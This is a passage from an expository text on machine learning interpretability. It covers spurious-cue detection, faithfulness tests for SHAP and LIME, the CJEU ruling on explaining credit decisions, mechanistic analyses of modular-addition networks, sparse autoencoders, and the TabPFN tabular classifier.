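The husky experiment suggests that explanations can lead people to suspect that a model relies on a spurious cue, as well as help them check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting cues in training images. They trained networks to judge age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and identify dog breeds. In some training sets they marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures of other classes made the network switch to the marked class more than 85 per cent of the time. In networks they counted as normal, the figure was below 10 per cent.

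When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged X-rays, heat maps from the affected networks did highlight it. Four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the hand X-rays, on a scale where 1 means identical to an ideal map showing only the tag. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same pictures. A developer who saw a highlighted tag might therefore wrongly conclude that a sound network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

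To test whether the methods could reveal a cue that nobody suspects, the researchers compared maps from affected and normal networks on pictures without the tag, since an inspector might have only those. They concluded that the methods gave no clear warning. The similarity scores are harder to interpret than this conclusion suggests. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 on the hand X-rays, which counts as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. But an inspector has no normal network to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from affected and normal networks, and argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all.

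Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them received a warning about possible false cues. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Affected network, no warning | Affected network, warning |
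|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the affected network's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Training pictures lowered the normal network's rating just as much. Only people who had received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the affected network. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies.

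The husky study was an easier case because the cue was visible in the pictures and the explanations covered a mistake that the cue had caused. Adebayo and colleagues describe the study as showing that Inception relied on snow, but Ribeiro's group had planted that fault in a small classifier built on the values Inception computes. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognise a visible cue when an explanation highlights it, but much weaker evidence that they would find a faint cue in a network without a planted fault.

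### Testing explanations for faithfulness

Someone who can't see a model's rule has to test indirectly whether an explanation matches it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that researchers' tests conflict with one another. Infidelity measures how badly the explanation's attributions predict changes in the model's output for inputs close to the one being explained. Sufficiency measures how much of the output is lost when only the features named in the explanation are kept, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when those features are removed, so a high score is good.

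Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 if a picture contains snow, pointed ears or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. For a picture with both, an explanation that lists only the snow gets a perfect sufficiency score, because snow alone keeps the output at 0.9. It gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because the ears keep the output at 0.9 when the snow is removed. Both scores are correct, but they measure different properties.

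Removing a feature can also produce an input unlike any the model was trained on. If a classifier was trained only on whole photographs, its output for a husky partly covered by grey squares may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary pictures. Madsen and colleagues therefore define faithfulness relative to a stated family of changes. The attribution must predict the effect of those changes to within a tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in that way. Steerling-8B was trained on text with blanked-out words, but most image classifiers weren't trained on images with grey patches.

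In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) test explanations without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the attributions agree with the model's behaviour. They trained 85 models to predict California house prices and 85 to predict red wine quality, and kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine models whose error was within 15 per cent of the best. They then shifted one feature at a time.

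| Result | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the top-ranked feature moved the prediction no more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between attributions and measured effects | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| "Irrelevant" features that still had an effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Cases where the top two shares were out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

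Random attributions would have a rank correlation of about zero, so SHAP and LIME both provide real information about these models. The order of the features is more reliable than the sizes of their shares, and a feature that either method rates as unimportant still has roughly a 30 per cent chance of mattering. Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed check doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, since a feature can have a small share and still matter in combination with others. Both problems involve predicting quantities from about ten columns, and such predictions are far easier to explain than classifications of photographs.

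*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a harder test, in which researchers changed the value of each of 116 features extracted from inside a language model and measured the effect. SHAP's scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear probe predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP's scores are therefore nearly useless for steering the model, since they don't predict which way a change will push it.

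These tests examine one model at a time, but retraining a model can change its attributions even when its accuracy stays the same. In the electrocardiogram study *Signal or noise?*, attribution maps from equally accurate networks trained with different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.52.

### What attributions are good for

Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that much of this criticism concerns questions the method was never built to answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats attribution narrowly, as dividing one prediction among its inputs, and describes the result as association, not cause. SHAP does this exactly for a model that is a sum of curves. In the pneumonia model, leaving aside the paired terms, it would give an 86-year-old's age a share of +0.35, the height of the age curve at that point. The share would not show whether the curve was rising or falling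 there, so one would still have to look at the curve.

The narrow task also excludes drawing conclusions about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus electrical noise, and another records the noise alone. The best predictor of the signal subtracts the second reading from the first, so an attribution method gives the second sensor some of the credit for the prediction, although its reading has no association with the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the methods that do this, and counts it as a flaw. But the model does use the second sensor, so it seems fairer to blame a reader who concludes that the sensor's reading is associated with the signal.

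*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) favors explanations that work like a statistic, where the reader knows which question the number answers. It argues that most attribution methods don't meet this standard. They are all meant to measure which features are "important", but their results differ too much for them all to be measuring the same thing.

The best practical evidence for attribution comes from text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages from an atheism newsgroup from those in a Christian one. It was 94.0 per cent accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, nearly always atheist ones. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the held-out messages, at 88.6 per cent, but more accurate on web pages about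 the same subjects, at 69.0 per cent against 57.3 for the original. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, compared explanations from both versions, and most chose the one that worked better on the web pages. Other recruits improved the original classifier by removing words that looked irrelevant, taking under four minutes a round.

Here the explanations did reveal a cue that the recruits didn't know about. The features were words, and "Posting" clearly has nothing to do with atheism. A highlighted patch of an X-ray is seldom as helpful, because the reader may not know what in the patch the network responded to. For pictures, Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attributions to confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects, on images that contain the cue and for the class it points to. Their own false alarms suggest that even then one should edit the cue out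 and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

### What a refused applicant is owed

These disputes have legal consequences in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that information must contain.

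A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which couldn't have been the assessment that led to the refusal. When she asked for more information, the firm pleaded trade secrecy. A Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each item of her data and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule.

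The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse its operator from explaining it. The Court added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

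If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austria could not keep its general rule excluding access to trade secrets. The right also applies to firms that only supply scores. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it.

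Following the Court's suggestion about different data requires facts that direct queries can supply but SHAP cannot. Suppose that, in the example of the two lending models, an applicant has neither a steady job nor a long credit history and the pass mark is 0.45. Relative to an applicant who has both, her Shapley values are −0.4 for the missing job and −0.3 for the missing history under either model. Under the additive model, a steady job alone would raise her score to 0.5 and get her the loan. Under the joint-effect model, it would raise her score only to 0.3, and she would need both. The lender can find out which is true by running its own model again with her data changed, even if no one understands the model.

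Such an answer reveals little about the model as a whole. Under Günther and colleagues' definition, explanations of this kind are uninformative about differentiable functions. An applicant who wants to contest one refusal doesn't need to understand the whole model, but she does need to know the effects of the right variations. A lender could truthfully report that five more years at the same address would have changed the result, but omit that a different postcode would have too.

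## The network that learned modular addition

An applicant who learns how different data would have changed her score still doesn't know how the lender's model computes it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained network's weights and internal values to try to work out the algorithm it uses. They have partly succeeded with very small networks. The standard example is a network that does modular addition, in which sums wrap round as they do on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1.

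Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained such a network to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so anyone can list every answer the network gives, but nobody knew how it computed them. Earlier sections treated two networks with the same outputs as the same classifier, even though they can use different methods to produce those outputs.

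### Numbers as angles

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It replaces each number with a list of 128 values called its embedding. An attention layer then combines information about the two numbers, in proportions that can depend on the numbers. A layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result, and weighted sums of those units give a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has about 227,000 weights.

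Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The algorithm that the researchers recovered works as follows, with p standing for the modulus.

1. Turn a into the angle 2πka/p and b into 2πkb/p, and store the cosine and sine of each. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers go round the circle.
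2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle with the school identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. Repeat for a few values of k and add up the scores.

With p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9 and the right answer is 2.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
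| a + b − c | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The right answer gets the highest score because it makes a + b − c a multiple of 7, which brings the angle back to zero, where the cosine is largest.

With p = 113, if the network used only frequency 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a slight error could change the result. The network mainly uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high on one frequency scores low on some of the others.

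### Weights, activations and removals

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the embeddings. Arbitrary embeddings would have been spread over all 56 possible frequencies, but these had sizeable amounts of only six, and later layers relied mainly on five of them. The weights that turn the 512 units into scores contained mainly the same five frequencies. A cosine and a sine wave for each of the five reproduced those weights with an error under 0.55 per cent of their size.

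The internal values also matched. The researchers read the units along the ten directions those waves define and found the cosines and sines of the combined angle, which explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. For 433 of the 512 units, a short formula in a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

Patterns like these could be a by-product of the real computation, so the researchers also removed parts of what the network computes. They measured the loss, which is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the units' values, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

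These tests are much stronger evidence than a probe's success, because they show that the network depends on the five frequencies. They also suggest that the rest of its computation is mostly noise, since the network performed better without it.

Knowing the frequencies also let the group measure how well saved versions of the network from different points in training would do with only the five final frequencies. This measure began to improve well before test accuracy, the network's accuracy on new pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network was building the wave method while still relying on memorised answers, and test accuracy hardly moved. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised part, and test accuracy jumped at the end of this gradual change. The researchers could identify the change only because they already knew the finished algorithm, and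 they could not predict when the jump would come.

### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock and argued that similar networks often use a different one. They trained two versions of the network to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight. The clock has to multiply values from a by values from b, which ordinary attention can do because its weights depend on the input, but fixed attention can't.

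Their alternative, which they called the pizza, averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies towards 1, and the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies towards 7. Both sums are 14, or 2 o'clock, and both midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Every possible sum has a line of its own, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The area around each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices. In the pizza, the score for candidate c is

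|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, this distance is zero and the method fails. On a clock face, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have the centre as their midpoint, although their sums differ. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

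The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in that network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. An account that is wrong about a central step can therefore still fit most of what a network does, and without the pizza formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have looked like decent support. Zhong and colleagues also measured how independent the right answer's score was of the gap between a and b, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85, as they expected if the first used the pizza method and the second used the clock method. When they varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the method switched sharply from one to the other.

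### Remainders instead of circles

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10, the only one in that range on both of these lists: 3, 10, 17, … and 10, 23, 36, …. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

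A prime such as 67 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so exact cosets are not available. A wave of frequency 11 modulo 67 repeats about every six numbers, so a unit that follows it responds most to 0, then to 6 and 61, then to 12 and 55. These are roughly the multiples of six, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. The unit is active for 33 of the 67 numbers, so alone it narrows down the answer only a little. Combining it with units of other frequencies singles out the right answer, the only one that fits them all.

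Their theorem shows how few frequencies this takes. If a network picks m frequencies at random and wants the right answer to lead every other by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible score, then with probability at least ρ it succeeds when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For a lead of a tenth with probability one half, the formula asks for four frequencies when n is 113 and twelve when n is a million. In networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies the researchers counted did grow roughly as the logarithm of n.

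This account is more general than the clock or the pizza. It describes what each unit responds to but not how attention and the ReLU units combine the two inputs, which is the step Zhong's group disputed.

### Are there two methods?

In December 2025, an enlarged version of the same group took up that step in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong's group had published and examined all the units of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to those units lay almost entirely in a flat disc. This is the pizza's geometry, and it is what we would expect if each unit receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the units' preferences lined up in nearly the same way whether attention was ordinary or fixed.

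They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, rather than added or combined by attention, produces the surface of a doughnut. Flattening that surface gives the disc, so they count all these networks as one family.

This is good evidence about the first layer of units, but the outputs of the two original networks still depended on the gap between a and b to very different degrees, as Zhong and colleagues measured. The newer networks all added modulo 59, so Nanda's own network was not among them. Whether we count one algorithm or two depends partly on whether we describe the shape of the internal values or how the final scores vary.

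### Permutations

Addition modulo n is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and always undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group. Doing two rearrangements in a row is equivalent to doing a single one, and a network can learn the result for all 14,400 ordered pairs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, extended the clock to such tables. In the proposed method, as Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, the network stores each operation as a matrix. It multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c, and adds up the diagonal entries. That sum is largest when c matches the combined effect of a and b. For rotations of a circle by an angle θ, the sum is 2 cos θ, so the method reduces to the clock's score.

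Stander, Yu and colleagues then trained networks under the same conditions and interpreted them differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). They found units tied to cosets, such as all the rearrangements that send the first object to third place. If one rearrangement sends the first object to third place and the next moves whatever is third to fourth, the combination sends the first object to fourth place. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer without any matrices. McCracken and colleagues regard this work as refuting the matrix account. Later in 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues offered another account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*.

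He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved a result that seems to favour matrices. When a two-layer network is trained on the full table of any finite group, each unit almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (with its mirror-image partner). Such a representation expresses the group's operations as matrices that cannot be split into smaller independent blocks, and it plays the part that a single frequency plays in addition. The proof relies on units that square their inputs instead of using ReLU, and on training with the full table, which leaves no new cases to test the network on.

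The theorem does not settle the dispute, because the same weights can fit both descriptions. A unit that responds only to where the first object goes also has weights in a single irreducible representation, apart from a constant. To choose between the descriptions, researchers have to examine how the network combines the units.

Most of the original measurements still stand despite these disputes. Nobody disputes that Nanda's network uses five frequencies or that removing one harms its performance. Researchers disagree about how networks combine the two inputs, how many networks a finding covers, and when two descriptions count as the same algorithm. Calling a network "understood" is vague when all its answers are already known, so it is more useful to ask what an explanation lets someone predict without running the network.

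### Proofs that measure understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this question precise. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running one of these networks on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with far less calculation.

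Each network gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copied what it attended to. The order of the numbers hardly mattered. A proof can therefore treat many inputs together, for example by tracking only the largest number, the last number and one other value at a time, which leaves at most 64³ (262,144) combinations. The proof has to assume the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover.

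| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's parts and ignore order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how each part works | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees in the table are averages over the 151 networks. The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two proofs take the same amount of work, but the one with the better analysis gives a guarantee twice as high. A shorter proof usually guarantees less, so one has to judge an explanation by both the length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee.

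The gap between 99.92 and 70.2 per cent comes largely from small errors that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points and four unexplained parts can each change that lead by up to 3. They rarely all push in the same direction, so the network is nearly always right. But a proof that doesn't account for how they combine must allow for a total change of 12 points, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues regard these compounding errors as the main obstacle to short proofs, and more layers will generally make them worse.

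*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading mechanistic explanations from any source, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Wu and colleagues used it to grade explanations of the permutation networks. They turned their own account into a useful guarantee for many of the networks they trained, but could not get one from the earlier accounts alone. This is a better way to settle such arguments than comparing how neatly each account fits a chosen plot.

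This kind of proof works only where someone can define the right answer and the range of inputs exactly. It can cover a model that finds the largest of four numbers, but not a photograph classifier's accuracy on real animals, because "wolf" has no exact definition.

### Choosing the right waves

Researchers can also miss a simple method by looking for it in the wrong terms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), by Furuta and colleagues, found that networks trained on modular multiplication lack the few clear frequencies seen in networks trained on addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that these frequencies seem to be missing only because of how the numbers are ordered.

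Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents when each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before repeating, so each number from 1 to 6 has an exponent, called its discrete logarithm. The exponent of 3 is 1 and the exponent of 6 is 3. These add to 4, and both 3⁴ and 3 × 6 equal 4 modulo 7. Nguyen trained a network with Nanda's settings to multiply modulo 113, then ordered the numbers by exponent before looking for waves.

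| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out in the embeddings | 0 | 4 |
| Units tuned to a single frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

One of the four frequencies only separates even exponents from odd ones, which is equivalent to testing whether a number is a perfect square modulo 113. The weights are the same in both columns. As with the two vocabularies for three true/false features, whether the network's method looks simple depends on the language the reader uses to describe it.

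Nguyen found the pattern in about 80 per cent of networks trained from random starting points, so roughly one in five may do something else. Nguyen examined the weights and the units' activity but ran no removal tests like Nanda's, so the evidence for the structure is stronger than the evidence for each step of the computation.

Multiplication modulo a composite number is harder, because it can't always be undone. For example, modulo 15, multiplying either 4 or 14 by 3 gives 12. Chen and colleagues studied a network that multiplies modulo 165 and found that its embeddings sort the numbers into eight classes according to the factors they share with 165. The numbers in each class form a group under multiplication, and the same waves appeared there.

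### A pattern that suggested a theorem

In these studies, the researchers already knew the mathematics and looked for it in the network. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, worked partly in the other direction. They studied the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles, which can all be built by combining three reflections. A string of reflections is called a word, and different words can give the same symmetry, as "first, second, first" and "second, first, second" do. The network had to identify which reflections could begin or end a shortest word for a given symmetry.

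When the task was to find the possible last letters, the final position attended mainly to every other letter, so the mathematicians conjectured that an alternative ending exists exactly when a letter recurs two places later at one of those alternate positions. When the task was to find the possible first letters, attention concentrated on the beginning of the word. They conjectured that the first six letters of a standard form always determine the answer, and the network still performed well when they hid all but the first five. They then proved both conjectures without the network's help. They think experts probably already know the results, though they found neither one published.

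The proofs hold whether or not anyone has interpreted the network correctly. Grigsby and colleagues did not recover its algorithm and list that as future work. A picture of where a network attends can be a useful hint about the problem it solves, even if the picture is too weak to establish the network's method.

### From thousands of weights to billions

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and applied to one small task. Steerling-8B, the language model with named concepts, has about 35,000 times as many weights as their network and performs a task for which no one could hope to find a formula inside the model.

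People have worked out small parts of how image classifiers work. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced how part of an Inception network detects curved edges, and checked their account by building a replacement for that part with weights they set by hand. Curve detection is an early step, far from the decision to label a picture "wolf".

The addition networks were easier to interpret than large networks because they were small and because mathematicians already knew that waves were a natural way to describe modular addition. In a large network, researchers must also work out which concepts to use to describe the computation. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, because the network represents more ideas than it has units. Suppose a layer has two values, and it marks football with (1, 0), medicine with (0, 1) and French text with (−0.7, −0.7).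 The first value changes with both football and French, and the second with both medicine and French, so neither value stands for one idea.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a separate small network that rewrites a layer's values as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, and it learns the dictionary by minimising

(error in rebuilding the layer's values)² + λ × (sum of the entries' strengths).

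The second term keeps most entries at zero for any one input. In the example, a dictionary of three entries could separate the three ideas. People or another language model then name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. Steerling-8B's developers chose their concepts beforehand and trained the network to use them, whereas a sparse autoencoder is used to look for concepts in an existing network.

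Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) is probably the most ambitious use of such dictionaries so far. In it, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the sum along one path and added the last digits modulo 10 along another, getting 5 from 6 and 9. The group reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each successful trace also explains only one answer, not the network's behaviour in general.

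Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a simple linear probe on the original values detected harmful requests better than dictionary entries did, especially for kinds of request missing from the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same layer of a language model with different random seeds. With 131,000 entries, only about 30 per cent were shared between seeds. Most of the dictionary therefore reflected the choice of seed as well as the network, much as 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed on pixelated images.

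A dictionary can be useful without being unique or complete. To repair a chest X-ray network, Fel and colleagues only needed to find the components that mattered for one fault. But the dictionaries reveal far less of a network's algorithm than the five frequencies do. They identify some of what a network represents, but mostly leave out the rule it uses to compute those things from the input.

Simon and colleagues think networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are hidden, since anyone with the files can record every weight and internal value. They think a mathematical theory of training could help by explaining why networks form the structures that interpretability researchers find. The theorem by He and colleagues is an early example of such an explanation, for two-layer networks and an answer table that fits on a screen.

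## TabPFN, a classifier that writes down no rule

The addition network is hard to read, but training stored one fixed rule in its weights. TabPFN, the pretrained network that ranked first on most of Gerber and Lloyd's tables, has no such rule for any particular problem. A user gives it a whole table of labelled cases and an unlabelled one, and it predicts the missing label in one pass. Its weights are the same whether the rows are patients, loans or the days when Aldo went out. There is no fitted model to inspect afterwards, because none of the weights came from the user's table.

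Networks of this kind are called prior-data fitted networks. As *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) explains, they are trained beforehand on other tables, with no further training or tuning on the user's table.

### Practice on invented tables

Müller and colleagues introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). Training repeats these steps.

1. Draw at random a process that could have produced a table.
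2. Generate a table from it, with a label for every row.
3. Hide the labels of some rows.
4. Let the network predict the hidden labels from the rest of the table, and adjust its weights to reduce the loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the right label.
5. Start again with a new process.

TabPFN's training tables come mainly from structural causal models, in which a formula computes each variable from a few others, usually with some noise. The generator uses some of the variables as columns and another as the label. Training uses a very large number of these tables. The first stage of the published recipe for TabICL, a similar network, has 100,000 steps with 512 tables each, or about 51 million tables.

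Aldo's problem shows what the network learns from this. Suppose the generator picks one of Mitchell's 973 conjunctions at random and uses it to label some random days. In a long enough run, Aldo's four days will turn up many times with their original labels, and the six surviving rules will have produced those tables equally often. Now consider a rainy, warm day with strong wind. Two of the six rules label it a good day, so its hidden label is "yes" in a third of these tables. The network receives the same input each time, so it must give the same output. Its average loss is 0.637 if it gives "yes" a probability of one third, 0.693 for one half, and 0.838 for one tenth. Training therefore pushes it towards one third, the share of surviving rules that label the day "yes".

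When the processes involve chance, some fit the table better than others, and they should count for more. The quantity that training approaches is

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, t) P(t | D), where P(t | D) = P(D | t) P(t) / Σ P(D | s) P(s).

Here D is the labelled table, x the new case and y a possible label. Both sums run over every process, written t in the first and s in the denominator. P(t) is how often the generator draws process t, and P(D | t) is the probability that t would produce the labels in the table. Suppose there are only two processes, equally common. Under one, Aldo enjoys 80 per cent of sunny days, and under the other 40 per cent. The table contains two sunny days, and Aldo enjoyed both. The first process produces that result with probability 0.64 and the second with 0.16, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the chance that he enjoys the next sunny day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 ×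 0.4 = 0.72.

Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution. For realistic sets of processes, nobody can compute it directly. The network learns to approximate it without computing any of the weights, because its average loss is the sum of two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain even if the exact average were known, which training cannot reduce. Training can reduce only the other part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the exact average and the network's output, which is zero only when the two match. As *ZEUS* (2025) notes, the match is exact only if the network is flexible enough, and a real network gets a limited amount of training. The argument also covers only the kinds of tables that the generator tends to produce, so it gives no assurance about, for example, hospital records that look like none of them.

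### A prior that people can sample but not list

The Oxford group drew random weights to find out which functions a small network is biased toward. TabPFN's designers choose its bias more deliberately, by drawing random processes and training the network on the data they produce. They can inspect any process they have drawn, and if they think real tables contain more columns with thousands of categories than the generated ones, they can change the generator to match.

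This makes the prior explicit only in a weak sense. Anyone with the generator can sample from it, but nobody can list the functions the trained network expresses, because the function differs for each possible table. The designers also control the prior less directly than it sounds. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that it trained roughly 100 models, varying about 50 settings for the architecture, the training and the invented tables. It then used the previous TabPFN, itself an unreadable network, to predict which of 10,000 further combinations would do well, and so to help choose the new model's prior.

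### The developer's scores and other people's

Most claims about TabPFN's accuracy rest on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data sets that its organisers chose from 1,053. According to *Position* (2026), 30 have two classes, 8 have more than two, and 13 involve predicting a quantity. The leaderboard combines the results into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about 76 per cent of comparisons.

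These figures come from TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs. In a single pass, TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, matched the accuracy of AutoGluon 1.4, a system that spends four hours tuning and combining many models. It beat XGBoost with default settings, a weak baseline, on every classification table of up to 10,000 rows and 500 features, and on 87 per cent of larger ones. *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) reports that one pass of the new model outperformed every other model on TabArena, including tuned models and combinations, and that a slower mode led all models from other developers by more than 200 points.

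Prior Labs has since replaced that model too. SAP bought the company in July 2026 for more than a billion euros, according to Tech.eu's *SAP acquires Prior Labs just 18 months after launch in €1B+ deal* (2026). Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks the September version first of 89 on TabArena. In November, Kong's *Mitra-v2* (2026) claimed the lead among single models for an Amazon network that also trains on invented tables. Kong attributed this to a wider mix of those tables.

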